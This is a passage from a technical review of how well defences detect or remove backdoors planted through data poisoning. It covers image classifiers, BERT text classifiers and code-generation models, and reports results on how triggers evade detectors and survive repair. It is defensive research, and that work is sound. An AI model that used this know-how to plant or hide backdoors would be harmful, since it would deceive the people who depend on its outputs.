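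The layer examined in the clothing classifier had 9,216 activations, compared with 128 in the digit classifier's. SCAn needed more than seven days to process the clothing dataset, so Guo and colleagues left it out. They also attribute Beatrix's failure to the large number of activations, since products of vectors become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Activation clustering avoids that problem by compressing its input to ten numbers, which may be why it beat Beatrix here.

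### Subtracting what clean examples can explain

SCAn and Beatrix describe a class by its statistics, so an unusual but genuine example can look suspicious. Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied hidden classes) designed SCR to solve this problem. It compares each example with its own clean counterpart, built from reference examples of the same class.

The counterpart is a weighted average of the reference activations h_j. The weights α_j cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and SCR chooses them separately for each example to minimise:

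‖h − Σ α_j h_j‖² + λ Σ α_j²

The second term discourages reliance on very few references. The residual, r = h − Σ α_j h_j, is the part of the activations that the counterpart cannot reproduce. Suppose a class has two references, (4, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0), and a poisoned example has activations (3.5, 0.5, 8). Ignoring the λ term, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which give (3.5, 0.5, 0). The residual is (0, 0, 8), so the subtraction has removed the example's ordinary variation and left the trigger's effect.

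A large residual does not prove poisoning, because 30 references cannot cover every kind of clean image. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share. It models them as two clouds, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown point u, and estimates u and the share of examples in each cloud. A class is suspicious only if its u is much longer than those of other classes, by more than ten MADs. Within a suspicious class, each example's score is the length of its residual in the direction of u, and SCR flags it if the score exceeds:

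cut-off = clean mean + t · clean standard deviation · √(1 + 1/m)

The mean and standard deviation come from the m clean references, each reconstructed from the others. With 30 references and a nominal false positive rate of 1%, t is about 2.46, so the cut-off is roughly 2.5 standard deviations above the clean mean.

Yang and colleagues tested what each step contributes by replacing it:

| Version | CIFAR-10: true / false positives | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
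|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Class average instead of tailored counterpart | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.01% | 44.4% / 0.04% |
| Length of residual instead of shared direction | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.02% | 25.5% / 0.03% |
| No screening of classes | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

Without class screening, SCR flags about half of all clean images, although its cut-off should flag only 1%. Yang and colleagues explain that u is fitted to the training examples under inspection, so it picks up any accidental pattern in them, and those examples then score higher along u than the references do.

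The same bias probably affects the target class even when screening works. If the screen selects only that class, all the false positives come from it. A false positive rate of 2.0% across CIFAR-10 then means SCR discards about a fifth of the target class's clean images. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where each class is a much smaller part of the data, rates of 0.4% and 0.2% correspond to more than 40% of the class. Consistent with this, the retrained networks' accuracy on the CIFAR-100 target class was 86.3% after SCR and 89.9% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images. The backdoors were gone, with average attack success below 1% on all three datasets.

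On the original, unpoisoned datasets SCR flagged no classes and removed nothing, which neither activation clustering nor spectral scoring can promise.

### Reading every layer

The detectors so far usually read one layer, and the best layer varies with the attack. Hou and colleagues designed FLARE to avoid having to choose. For every channel in every hidden layer, it takes the network's stored average and variance for that channel, and finds the position in the image where the activation is least likely under the corresponding bell curve:

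r = min over positions of φ(a; μ, σ²)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at activation a, so r is low if the channel contains an unusually large or small value anywhere. The r values from all channels and layers form one long list per image. UMAP compresses these lists, and a density-based algorithm called HDBSCAN then groups the images into a tree that shows how clusters split as the required density rises.

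FLARE clusters the whole training set at once, which lets it find poison spread over many labels. The danger is that the split follows the ordinary classes. Because the deepest layers separate classes most, FLARE drops them one at a time until the larger cluster stays together over a wide enough range of densities. It then splits the data in two and flags the cluster that persists over the wider range:

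stability = density at which the cluster breaks up − density at which it first appears

Poisoned images share a trigger, so they should form a tight group that lasts. The detection rule does not use cluster size, clean references or the amount of poison. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, omitting the step that drops layers raised the false positive rate from zero to 20.2%. Extracting and clustering the activations added only 180 seconds to 1,365 seconds of training.

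FLARE found at least 98% of the poisoned samples in all eight single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, and it worked against the all-to-all and untargeted attacks described earlier. It found 92.1% of the poisoned samples from Adap-Patch, an attack designed to mix poisoned and clean activations, with 1.1% false positives. In nearly all these tests, 10% of the data was poisoned.

### Nine detectors on twelve attacks

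The broadest recent comparison is the one Yang and colleagues ran to evaluate SCR. Besides the methods already described, it covers four others:

- PSBD measures how predictions shift when the defender randomly switches off parts of the network.
- AGPD examines the directions in which activations would have to change to alter the output.
- Confusion training trains the network further on deliberately mislabelled clean examples.
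- SAM-Beatrix applies Beatrix to a network trained in a way that strengthens the backdoor's signal.

The table gives the average share of poison found and the average false positive rate:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (12 attacks) | CIFAR-100 (9 attacks) | Tiny-ImageNet (9 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
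| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% |
| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% |

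Activation clustering was not among the nine methods, so there is no figure for it under these conditions. Every attack had a single target class and a success rate above 80%, and most poison rates were 1% or 5%. SPECTRE had the advantage of knowing the target class and the number of poisoned images. The methods that need clean data received 30 reference images per class. That is 300 images for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, and each of the last two amounts is 6% of the training set. Collecting that many trustworthy images may be hard, particularly if the poison is clean-label and a person cannot see the trigger.

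SCR's lead is large and consistent, and its lowest score for any attack on any dataset was 98.2%. However, its own developers made the comparison. Even a 2% false positive rate is also noticeable when poison is rare. For the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10, at a poison rate of 1%, SCR would flag about 490 poisoned images and 500 clean ones.

Several of the averages combine near-perfect results with complete failures. In all four CIFAR-10 attacks with a 5% poison rate, SCAn identified the target class and then found at least 90% of the poison with no false positives. At 1% or 2%, it identified the class in only one of eight attacks. This drop would be expected from a statistic proportional to a(1 − a)D², which Ma and colleagues had already criticised for depending on the amount of poison.

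The amount of poison does not fully explain these failures, because one of them was TaCT at a 2% poison rate with 3% cover images. Tang and colleagues reported almost perfect detection at the same rates on CIFAR-10. They estimated S from 1,000 clean images, while Yang and colleagues had 300, too few to determine how the 512 units in ResNet-18's last hidden layer vary together. This shortage may be why SCAn failed on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, which had more classes and therefore thousands of clean images, it identified the target class in six of nine attacks.

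SCAn's results on CIFAR-100 also show that it can work when most of a class is poisoned. At a 5% poison rate, about 2,500 poisoned images join a class of 500, a share of 83%, yet SCAn found 95.6% of the *BadNets* poison. The version Tang and colleagues describe for screening new inputs treats the group with fewer known-clean images as poisoned. Such a rule works at any share of poison, unlike the size rule in Guo and colleagues' tests.

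Beatrix did poorly against some of the attacks it was designed to detect. Against WaNet, whose warping looks different in every image, it missed more than 40% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and about 85% on CIFAR-100.

### Why FLARE scored so much lower than in its own paper

FLARE's average of 41% on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores that Hou and colleagues report. The most obvious difference is the amount of poison:

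| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Hou and colleagues: poison rate | Poison found | Yang and colleagues: poison rate | Poison found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10% | 100% | 1% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Blend | 10% | 100% | 1% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| Label-consistent | 10% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 10% | 98.1% | 5% | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| ISSBA | 10% | 100% | 5% | 0.9% | 49.7% |

A lower poison rate could explain the *BadNets* result, since a group of 500 images is easier to overlook than one of 5,000, but it cannot explain the ISSBA result. Hou and colleagues also tested ISSBA at poison rates between 2% and 10% and found nearly all the poisoned images at every rate tested. FLARE also succeeded against two attacks at a 1% poison rate.

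When FLARE failed, it seems to have split the data between ordinary classes and flagged the clean ones that formed the most stable cluster. Its false positives often amounted to whole classes. In three of the failures on CIFAR-10, it flagged between 9% and 10% of the clean images, or about one class out of ten. In two others it flagged about 20%, or two classes, and for ISSBA about 50%, or five. In its failures on CIFAR-100 it often flagged close to 1%, and on Tiny-ImageNet close to 0.5%, again about one class each. Dropping the deepest layers should prevent this, but that step depends on a threshold for how stable the larger cluster must be. When Hou and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.03 to 0.04, false positives for the label-consistent attack rose from zero to 33.9%. Differences in how the two groups trained the network could plausibly have had a similar effect.

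The comparison also left out the attacks FLARE was built for. SCR's class screening relies on one class standing out from the rest, but in an all-to-all attack every class would contain a shift. Yang and colleagues list attacks with several targets as future work, so FLARE may remain the better choice against them, provided it does not split the data by class.

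## How does it compare with other kinds of backdoor defence?

Activation clustering and its successors search for poison in the activations of a trained network. Other defences look at how each example behaves during training, test a finished model for a hidden trigger, or screen inputs once the model is in use. Some find poison that clustering misses, and some work without the training data, which clustering needs. But a defender must examine the training data to identify which examples are poisoned.

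### Unlearning what the network learned fastest

A network usually learns a trigger sooner than it learns to recognise real objects. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. The average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in all nine attacks, and in six the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

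Discarding the images with the lowest loss is not enough. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and 50 or 100 of them can sustain a strong attack. After about 20 passes, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore changes the quantity that training minimises. In the first stage, with ℓ as the ordinary loss on an example, it minimises:

sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ

Above 0.5, training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5 the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples hover around 0.5, while poisoned ones tend to fall straight through. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the second stage, training minimises:

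average loss on the remaining data − average loss on the isolated examples

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the link between the trigger and its label. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, so at a poison rate of 10% at least 4,500 poisoned images remain in the other group and still train the network to respond to the trigger. But the formula averages each group separately, so each isolated image counts 99 times as much as an image in the larger group. If all 500 are poisoned, together they outweigh the remaining poisoned images by 11 to 1. Even with half the dataset poisoned, the ratio is about 2 to 1. This probably helps explain why Li and colleagues could remove a backdoor at a poison rate of 50% by isolating 1% of the data.

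The method always unlearns something, even when the data contain no poison. When Qi and colleagues ran it on clean German traffic signs, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 84.0%. Hou and colleagues used it against four single-target attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, and it eliminated all four backdoors but lowered ordinary accuracy by 14 to 28 percentage points.

It also depends on the network learning the trigger quickly. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, found two cases where this fails. When a trigger worked only on images from one source class, the poisoned images often had a higher loss than the clean ones. The same was true throughout training for Narcissus, a clean-label attack that computes its trigger by optimisation and needs to poison only 0.05% of the data.

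### Clustering the loss curves

Gao and colleagues still use the loss, but they look at how it fluctuates late in training instead of how fast it falls at the start. Their detector, Telltale, works in four steps:

1. Train a network normally, recording every example's loss after each pass, and discard the part of the record before training settles.
2. Compress each remaining curve with a small recurrent network, a type of network designed for sequences.
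3. Apply a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into slow and fast rhythms.
4. Group the results with DBSCAN, which can leave a clean dataset as one cluster.

Suppose one example's loss over four passes is 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and another's is 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3. Both average 0.2. If we ignore the compression step, the transform gives the first example a strength of 0.4 at the highest frequency and zero at the lower one, and gives the second zero at the highest and 0.28 at the lower one. The transform therefore describes the two curves quite differently, although they contain the same four numbers.

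On CIFAR-10, Telltale found 99.9% of the images poisoned with the BadNets patch and 97.3% of those poisoned by WaNet's warping, with about 0.2% false positives. The network did not assign 40 of the 67 missed WaNet images to the target class, so those 40 had probably contributed little to the backdoor. Telltale also found 24 of the 25 images poisoned by Narcissus, but with a false positive rate of 0.61%, it flagged about 300 clean images too. Losing 300 images from 50,000 does little harm, but someone checking the flagged images by hand would find that more than 90% were clean.

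When k-means replaced DBSCAN, it found 97.1% of the poisoned samples in one dataset but also flagged 51% of the samples in a clean dataset. This again shows the risk of always splitting the data in two.

Unlike activation clustering, which divides the data by class, Telltale does not need classes. Gao and colleagues tested it on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. They added a white square to 1% of the faces and changed the recorded age to 50. Telltale found every poisoned photograph, with 0.04% false positives. Hou and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues did not report results for all-to-all attacks.

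### Making clean images impossible to learn

Qi and colleagues developed confusion training, which deliberately damages the network's ability to learn from clean examples rather than relying on poisoned ones to behave differently on their own.

The defender starts with a network trained on the suspect data and a small clean reference set. At each further training step, the defender takes one batch from the suspect data and one from the reference set, gives every reference image a random wrong label, and minimises:

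[loss on the suspect batch + (λ − 1) · loss on the mislabelled batch] / λ

The mislabelled images dominate training because their weight, λ − 1, is greater than 1. A network trained this way on road signs can no longer connect the features of a speed-limit sign with the correct label. But none of the mislabelled images has a yellow square, so the network still links the square to "speed limit". After several rounds, the defender flags the examples whose labels the network still predicts. The wrong labels change at every step because the network could otherwise memorise them while still fitting the clean data.

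Qi and colleagues found at least 94% of the poison in all 20 combinations of attack and dataset in their main tests, with at most 3.5% false positives. These combinations included the attacks designed to mix poisoned and clean activations, against which activation clustering found no poison. Those tests used 2,000 clean images. With only 250, the method found at least 84% of the poison on CIFAR-10, but false positives reached 21% for one attack. Two of the four network designs they tried often failed.

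Confusion training can work only if the network can still learn the trigger after losing the ordinary features. Gao and colleagues found that it caught only 12% of the poison in a Narcissus attack (three of 25 images). They describe the Narcissus trigger as built from semantic features, so the mislabelled batches probably destroy the trigger's effect along with the ordinary features.

Confusion training has given conflicting results against all-to-all attacks. It detected 86.6% of the poison in Qi and colleagues' tests at a poison rate of 1%, but between 0.4% and 15.5%, depending on the trigger, in Hou and colleagues' tests at a rate of 10%. More poison usually makes a backdoor easier to learn, so the difference in poison rate does not obviously explain the gap. The lower figures make some sense because an all-to-all backdoor relies on recognising the object, and confusion training removes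 that ability.

### Does training on one part of the data help with another?

If a network trains only on clean road signs, it learns nothing about the yellow square and gets the doctored stop signs "wrong". Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, group data by this kind of failure. For two sets of examples S and T, they define:

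ε(S | T) = average error on S after training on a random share of S and T combined

The error is ε(S) without T and ε(S | T) with T added. The set T is incompatible with S if adding it does not reduce the error, meaning that ε(S) ≤ ε(S | T). Jin and colleagues prove that if poisoned and clean data are incompatible, the smallest subset with the lowest possible error contains only poisoned data or only clean data.

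Searching all subsets would take far too long, so the algorithm approximates the search. It trains on a random sample, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, trains on a sample of those, and repeats this with fewer examples each time. It then removes the resulting subset from the data and starts again on the rest.

The defender trains one network on each subset to decide which subsets are clean. Each network votes for any subset if it classifies more than half of it correctly, and its vote counts in proportion to the size of its own training subset. Suppose 1,000 images form two clean subsets of 400 and a poisoned subset of 200. The networks trained on the clean subsets vote for both clean subsets, which gives each 800 votes. The poisoned subset gets only its own 200 votes, short of the 500 it needs. An attacker who poisoned more than half of the data could win the vote, but the rule does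 not depend on the poisoned share of a single class, as activation clustering does.

Jin and colleagues' defence reduced attack success to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Against the standard corrupted-label attack, it succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios, compared with 5 for the best of three earlier defences. Its main drawback is computation, since the defender trains repeatedly to split the data into subsets and then once more on each subset. The defence could also miss clean-label poison that a network trained on clean data classifies correctly, because the poison and the clean data would then look compatible. Jin and colleagues tested one clean-label attack, but it used adversarial perturbations, which make the images harder to classify.

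### Searching a finished model for a trigger

Activation clustering needs the training data, which someone who downloads a trained model usually doesn't have. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses the model and a set of clean images instead. Its premise is that if a backdoor targets the class "speed-limit sign", changing a few pixels is enough to make the model put any image in that class, whereas getting every image classified as a "stop sign", which has no backdoor, should take a much larger change.

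For each label, the defender searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

altered image = (1 − m) · image + m · Δ

The search minimises the loss for the chosen label plus λ times the sum of the mask values, so it favours small patterns that still change almost every image's classification. This produces one candidate trigger per label. The defender then looks for a label whose trigger is unusually small:

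anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

Suppose the trigger sizes for seven labels are 12, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75. The median is 60 and the median distance from it (the MAD) is 10, so the index for the trigger of size 12 is 48/14.8, or about 3.2. Wang and colleagues treat any unusually small trigger with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2. But in a model that recognises 1,283 people, the test also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor.

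The recovered triggers worked, but they did not always look like the originals. For a digit classifier, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the real one and covered the equivalent of 12 pixels, compared with 16 in the original. For a face-recognition model with a square trigger of 3,481 pixels, the search found a different pattern of about 311 pixels elsewhere in the image.

The test misses large triggers because they are no smaller than the patterns that cause misclassification as a label with no backdoor. On 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger exceeded 14 × 14 pixels. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoor, since small triggers were no longer unusual. Detecting a trigger that works on only one source class requires a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, which multiplies the computation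 by the number of labels.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, also work from the classifier and clean examples, but they target imperceptible triggers. Their method estimates the trigger and infers the source and target classes, though it does not identify the poisoned training images.

### Pruning units that clean data leave idle

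Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, is meant to remove a backdoor without first finding its trigger. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the units that hardly respond and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. If a separate group of units detects the trigger, as in the traffic-sign network from *BadNets*, those units should be idle on clean images.

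Fine-Pruning worked in some tests and failed in others. When Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with the *BadNets* patch, it reduced attack success from 100% to 0.8%. When Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3%, attack success remained at 100%. Qi and colleagues attribute the method's poor results to the low poison rates in their tests. In both experiments, accuracy on clean images fell by about ten percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet, attack success stayed above 95% in all four of Hou and colleagues' single-target tests, even though the poison rate was again 10%.

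### Backdoors that survive the repair

Fine-tuning on clean images may not be enough to remove a backdoor, because clean images never contain the trigger and so don't contradict the hidden rule. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with one that adds the recovered trigger to a fifth of the images and keeps their correct labels. In both cases they trained for one more pass over a tenth of the original training data, or all of it for the 65-person face model.

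| Model | Attack success before | After clean images only | After images with the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Faces, square trigger | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |

In the last two models, the attackers had designed the trigger to activate particular units in an existing network and then retrained the network. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a backdoor is easier to disturb because it depends on a few finely adjusted units. The other four models came from ordinary data poisoning, the kind of attack that activation clustering addresses. Clean fine-tuning barely affected them, though a longer run might have worked better.

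A repaired model can also pass the defender's own check while its backdoor still works. Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of units in one layer of the square-trigger model that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3%. A defender who has only the recovered trigger cannot measure how well the original works.

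Backdoors are hard to remove partly because networks store them redundantly. In the traffic-sign model, the most affected 1% of units in a layer were enough to sustain the attack, but Wang and colleagues had to remove about 30% to stop it. Hou and colleagues cite work by Zhu and others showing that a backdoor can persist after a repair and become active again when the model is in use.

Training a new network on cleaned data avoids inheriting the old weights, but it fails if too much poison remains. On Tiny-ImageNet, confusion training found 94.1% of the images poisoned with a faint overlay, leaving about 590 of the 10,000 poisoned images in the data. Hou and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 100% after retraining.

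### Screening inputs as they arrive

STRIP leaves the model as it is and tests each input. Yansong Gao, the lead author of the work on loss curves, introduced it with another group in 2019. The defender blends several clean images into an incoming picture, one at a time, and runs the blends through the model. An ordinary stop sign soon becomes unrecognisable, so the predictions vary. If the picture carries a strong trigger, the model keeps predicting the target class. The defender measures this with entropy, where p is the probability assigned to each class:

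H = −Σ p log₂ p

Low average entropy across the blends suggests a trigger. A prediction of 98% for one class and 2% for another has an entropy of 0.14 bits, while an even spread over four classes has an entropy of 2 bits.

STRIP can also examine training images, so it can be compared directly with activation clustering. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that STRIP caught at least 99.8% of the poison in the Trojan, label-consistent and Dynamic attacks, whereas activation clustering caught none. In all three attacks, poison made up only 3% of the target class. Such a small share affects the k-means step in activation clustering, but not STRIP, which tests each image separately.

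STRIP caught only 4.3% of the poison from WaNet, whose warping covers the whole image, and 14.0% from the faint overlay. Activation clustering caught 94.8% and 65.6%. STRIP's blending probably weakens these triggers along with the rest of the image. STRIP also found only about half of the poison when the trigger worked on a single source class, because the prediction then depends on the object as well as the trigger. It wrongly flagged about 10% of clean images, which would be a serious nuisance in a system that rejects suspicious inputs.

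Neural Cleanse offers another input filter, which rejects inputs that strongly activate the same units as a trigger the defender has already recovered. At a false positive rate of 5%, the filter missed less than 1.7% of triggered inputs in the four models backdoored through poisoned data, but 28.5% in one of the other two models.

### What each defence needs and returns

Activation clustering can identify suspicious training examples, but a user who has only the finished model cannot use it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) similarly notes that defenders can inspect poisoned data only when the threat comes from data they have collected.

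| Defence | Training data | Clean data | Training required | Access to the model's internals | Result | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Yes | No | One network to examine the data, another after removal | Activations | Suspected examples | The defender owns labelled data but has no trusted sample, and poison is a moderate share of a class |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Yes | No | One modified run | Weights, during training | A trained model | The defender needs a model more than a list of bad examples |
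| Telltale | Yes | No | One full run, another after removal | None beyond the loss | Suspected examples | The poison is rare, or the task has no classes |
| Confusion training | Yes | Yes, labels optional | Several rounds, then retraining | Weights, during training | Suspected examples | The defender has a trusted sample and expects a sophisticated attack |
| Incompatibility clustering | Yes | No | Many runs | Weights, during training | A cleaned dataset | Computation is cheap and most of the data are clean |
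| Neural Cleanse | No | Yes | None to detect, a short run to repair | Gradients | Target label, approximate trigger, repaired model | The user has only a model and suspects a small trigger |
| Fine-Pruning | No | Yes | A short run | Activations and weights | An altered model | The user has only a model and can accept lower accuracy |
| STRIP | No | Yes | None | None, only output probabilities | A verdict on each input | The model is already in use |

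A list of poisoned examples has uses that a repaired model does not. Gao and colleagues consider a company that buys data from many contributors and sells it to many customers. The company can clean the data once, before any customer trains on it, and identify the contributor who supplied the poison. If the company relied on defences for finished models instead, each customer would have to test and repair every network separately.

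The defender can also examine the data with a small network and then train a much larger one. Qi and colleagues used an 11-million-parameter network for confusion training, then trained a vision transformer of about 150 million parameters on the cleaned ImageNet data. The transformer's accuracy was about 81%, compared with about 67% for the smaller design, and the three triggers they tested never worked.

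### Results on the same attacks

Qi and colleagues ran most of these defences on the same poisoned datasets and counted a defence as successful if it brought attack success below 20%. The totals below follow from their results:

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attacks stopped, out of 11 | Traffic signs: attacks stopped, out of 9 | Accuracy after use on clean CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.1% |
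| Activation clustering | 5 | 5 | 91.6% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 4 | 3 | 91.6% |
| Confusion training | 11 | 9 | 92.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6 | 2 | 93.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | 2 | 1 | 82.9% |
| STRIP, used on training data | 5 | 3 | 92.8% |

Activation clustering compares well with every defence here except confusion training, which the researchers designed themselves. Most of these tests used low poison rates, which are hard for both k-means and Fine-Pruning. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse stopped the label-consistent attack, the Dynamic attack and an attack limited to a single source class, all of which activation clustering missed. Activation clustering stopped WaNet and the clean-label attack SIG, whose triggers cover the whole image. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small trigger, failed against both.

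At a poison rate of 10%, Hou and colleagues found little difference between activation clustering and confusion training in most single-target attacks on CIFAR-10. The main exception was the faint overlay, where confusion training found all the poison and activation clustering found none. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet. Confusion training found between 79% and 100% of the poison in four attacks there, while activation clustering found none in two of them, 47% in another and 62% in the fourth. With 200 classes, poison at that rate makes up about 95% of the target class, so k-means may have split the poisoned majority in two or put the few clean images in the smaller cluster. Confusion training did worse on unpoisoned data. It flagged 18.7% of clean Tiny-ImageNet images, while activation clustering flagged 0.5%. On clean CIFAR-10, confusion training flagged 7.9% and activation clustering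 flagged 7.3%.

More recent comparisons rarely test activation clustering. Gao and colleagues compared only its requirements in 2025, and the 2026 tests of SCR left it out. Confusion training did worse in those tests than its developers had reported. The smaller reference set of 300 clean images probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Qi and colleagues had done better with 250.

Most published tests also plant one backdoor at a time. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, argue that this is unrealistic for data collected from the internet, which several attackers may have poisoned independently. They showed that one model can learn several backdoors at once without losing much accuracy on clean inputs. Two triggers aimed at the same class could produce three groups of activations, and k-means with two clusters would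 have to merge two of them. Neural Cleanse has a similar difficulty. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one traffic-sign label, a single search found only one, and they needed three rounds of searching and repair to bring every trigger's success rate below 5%.

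## Does the method carry over to text, code and large language models?

Activation clustering carries over to text classifiers with little change, but it is much harder to apply to models that write code or prose, which lack several things the method relies on:

| What the method relies on | In a classifier | In a model that generates text |
|---|---|---|
| A label to group examples by | One of a few fixed classes | A free-form answer, rarely the same twice |
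| A poisoned group large enough to split off | The target label gathers the poison in one class | The poison is scattered through the whole dataset |
| One activation vector per example | The last hidden layer gives one per input | The model gives one for every token (a word or part of a word) |

The lack of class labels matters most, because the method can no longer search for poison within a single class. In a classifier with ten equal classes, if 1% of the training data is poisoned and all of it carries the same target label, it makes up about 9% of that class. Without labels, the poison is only 1% of the data being clustered.

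### Text classifiers

The film reviews in the original experiments showed that the method can work on text, but the trigger was a fixed signature and the network was small. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, adapted the idea to BERT, a pretrained language model that engineers often fine-tune as a classifier. Their method, CUBE, has four steps:

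1. Train the classifier on the untrusted data and record each example's last hidden state.
2. Compress these activations to ten dimensions with UMAP.
3. Group them with HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm that FLARE also uses.
4. For each label, keep only the largest cluster and discard everything else.

Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on SST-2, a set of 6,920 short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They poisoned 10% of the sentences, chosen at random from both classes, so about 18% of the target class was poisoned. The table gives attack success after each defence:

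| Defence | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 77.3% |
| ONION (removes words that make a sentence less fluent) | 29.9% | 49.8% | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| BKI (looks for suspicious keywords) | 15.8% | 33.6% | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| STRIP | 99.8% | 28.6% | 88.7% | 83.5% |
| RAP (perturbs the input and watches the prediction) | 90.8% | 27.2% | 93.4% | 84.8% |
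| CUBE | 15.9% | 24.0% | 45.6% | 22.4% |
| Removing exactly the poison | 12.3% | 15.4% | 32.5% | 29.0% |

The limit in the last row is well above zero because rewriting a sentence to add the trigger sometimes misleads even a clean classifier. CUBE came close to that limit for three of the four triggers. The earlier defences did nothing against triggers based on sentence structure or style, which have no single word to find. On unpoisoned data, CUBE lowered accuracy only from 91.1% to 90.7%.

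CUBE does much worse when there is less poison. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested it on SST-2 with 0.3% corrupted-label poison, which is about 21 sentences, or 0.6% of the target class. CUBE lowered the strongest attack's success rate only from 95.6% to 92.2%. With 3% clean-label poison, about 6% of the target class, the rate fell from 94.2% to 92.5%.

K-means would probably miss groups this small, but CUBE's rule should remove even a tiny group if it lies apart from the largest cluster. Most of the poisoned sentences must therefore have stayed inside that cluster, which suggests that the classifier's activations for them were too similar to those for clean sentences.

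### Code models

In code search, a model takes a description in ordinary language and returns matching code. An attacker can plant a backdoor that makes it return vulnerable code. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) used activation clustering to split the code snippets into two groups and detected less than 35% of the poisoned snippets, with false positive rates above 10%. If 500 of 10,000 snippets were poisoned, a detector with rates of exactly 35% and 10% would flag 175 poisoned snippets and 950 clean ones.

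Spectral scoring found less than 10% of the poison in the same tests. Against another code-search attack, *BadCS* (2023), its best result was 28.85%.

Some of these failures may come from poor settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual configuration was suboptimal in more than two-thirds of attack scenarios. Scoring examples on more than ten directions worked better at low poison rates, and on three or fewer at high rates. This fits the earlier calculation, since a small poisoned group adds little variance. But a defender can't choose the number of directions this way without knowing the poison rate.

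Poison without a trigger is even harder to detect. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied models that write Python code from a description. The attacker replaces secure code in the training data with insecure code that does the same job, and leaves the description unchanged. The model then writes insecure code for similar requests.

Improta fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, and tried activation clustering with two ways of compressing the activations and two clustering algorithms. Neither activation clustering nor spectral scoring reliably isolated the poisoned examples.

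For spectral scoring, the choice of activations may explain much of this. Improta took them from the encoder, the part of the network that reads the description. The encoder produces the same activations for a description whether it is paired with secure or insecure code, so they can't reveal that the code was switched. At best, they could show that the attacker had targeted a particular kind of description.

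### Two hundred and fifty documents

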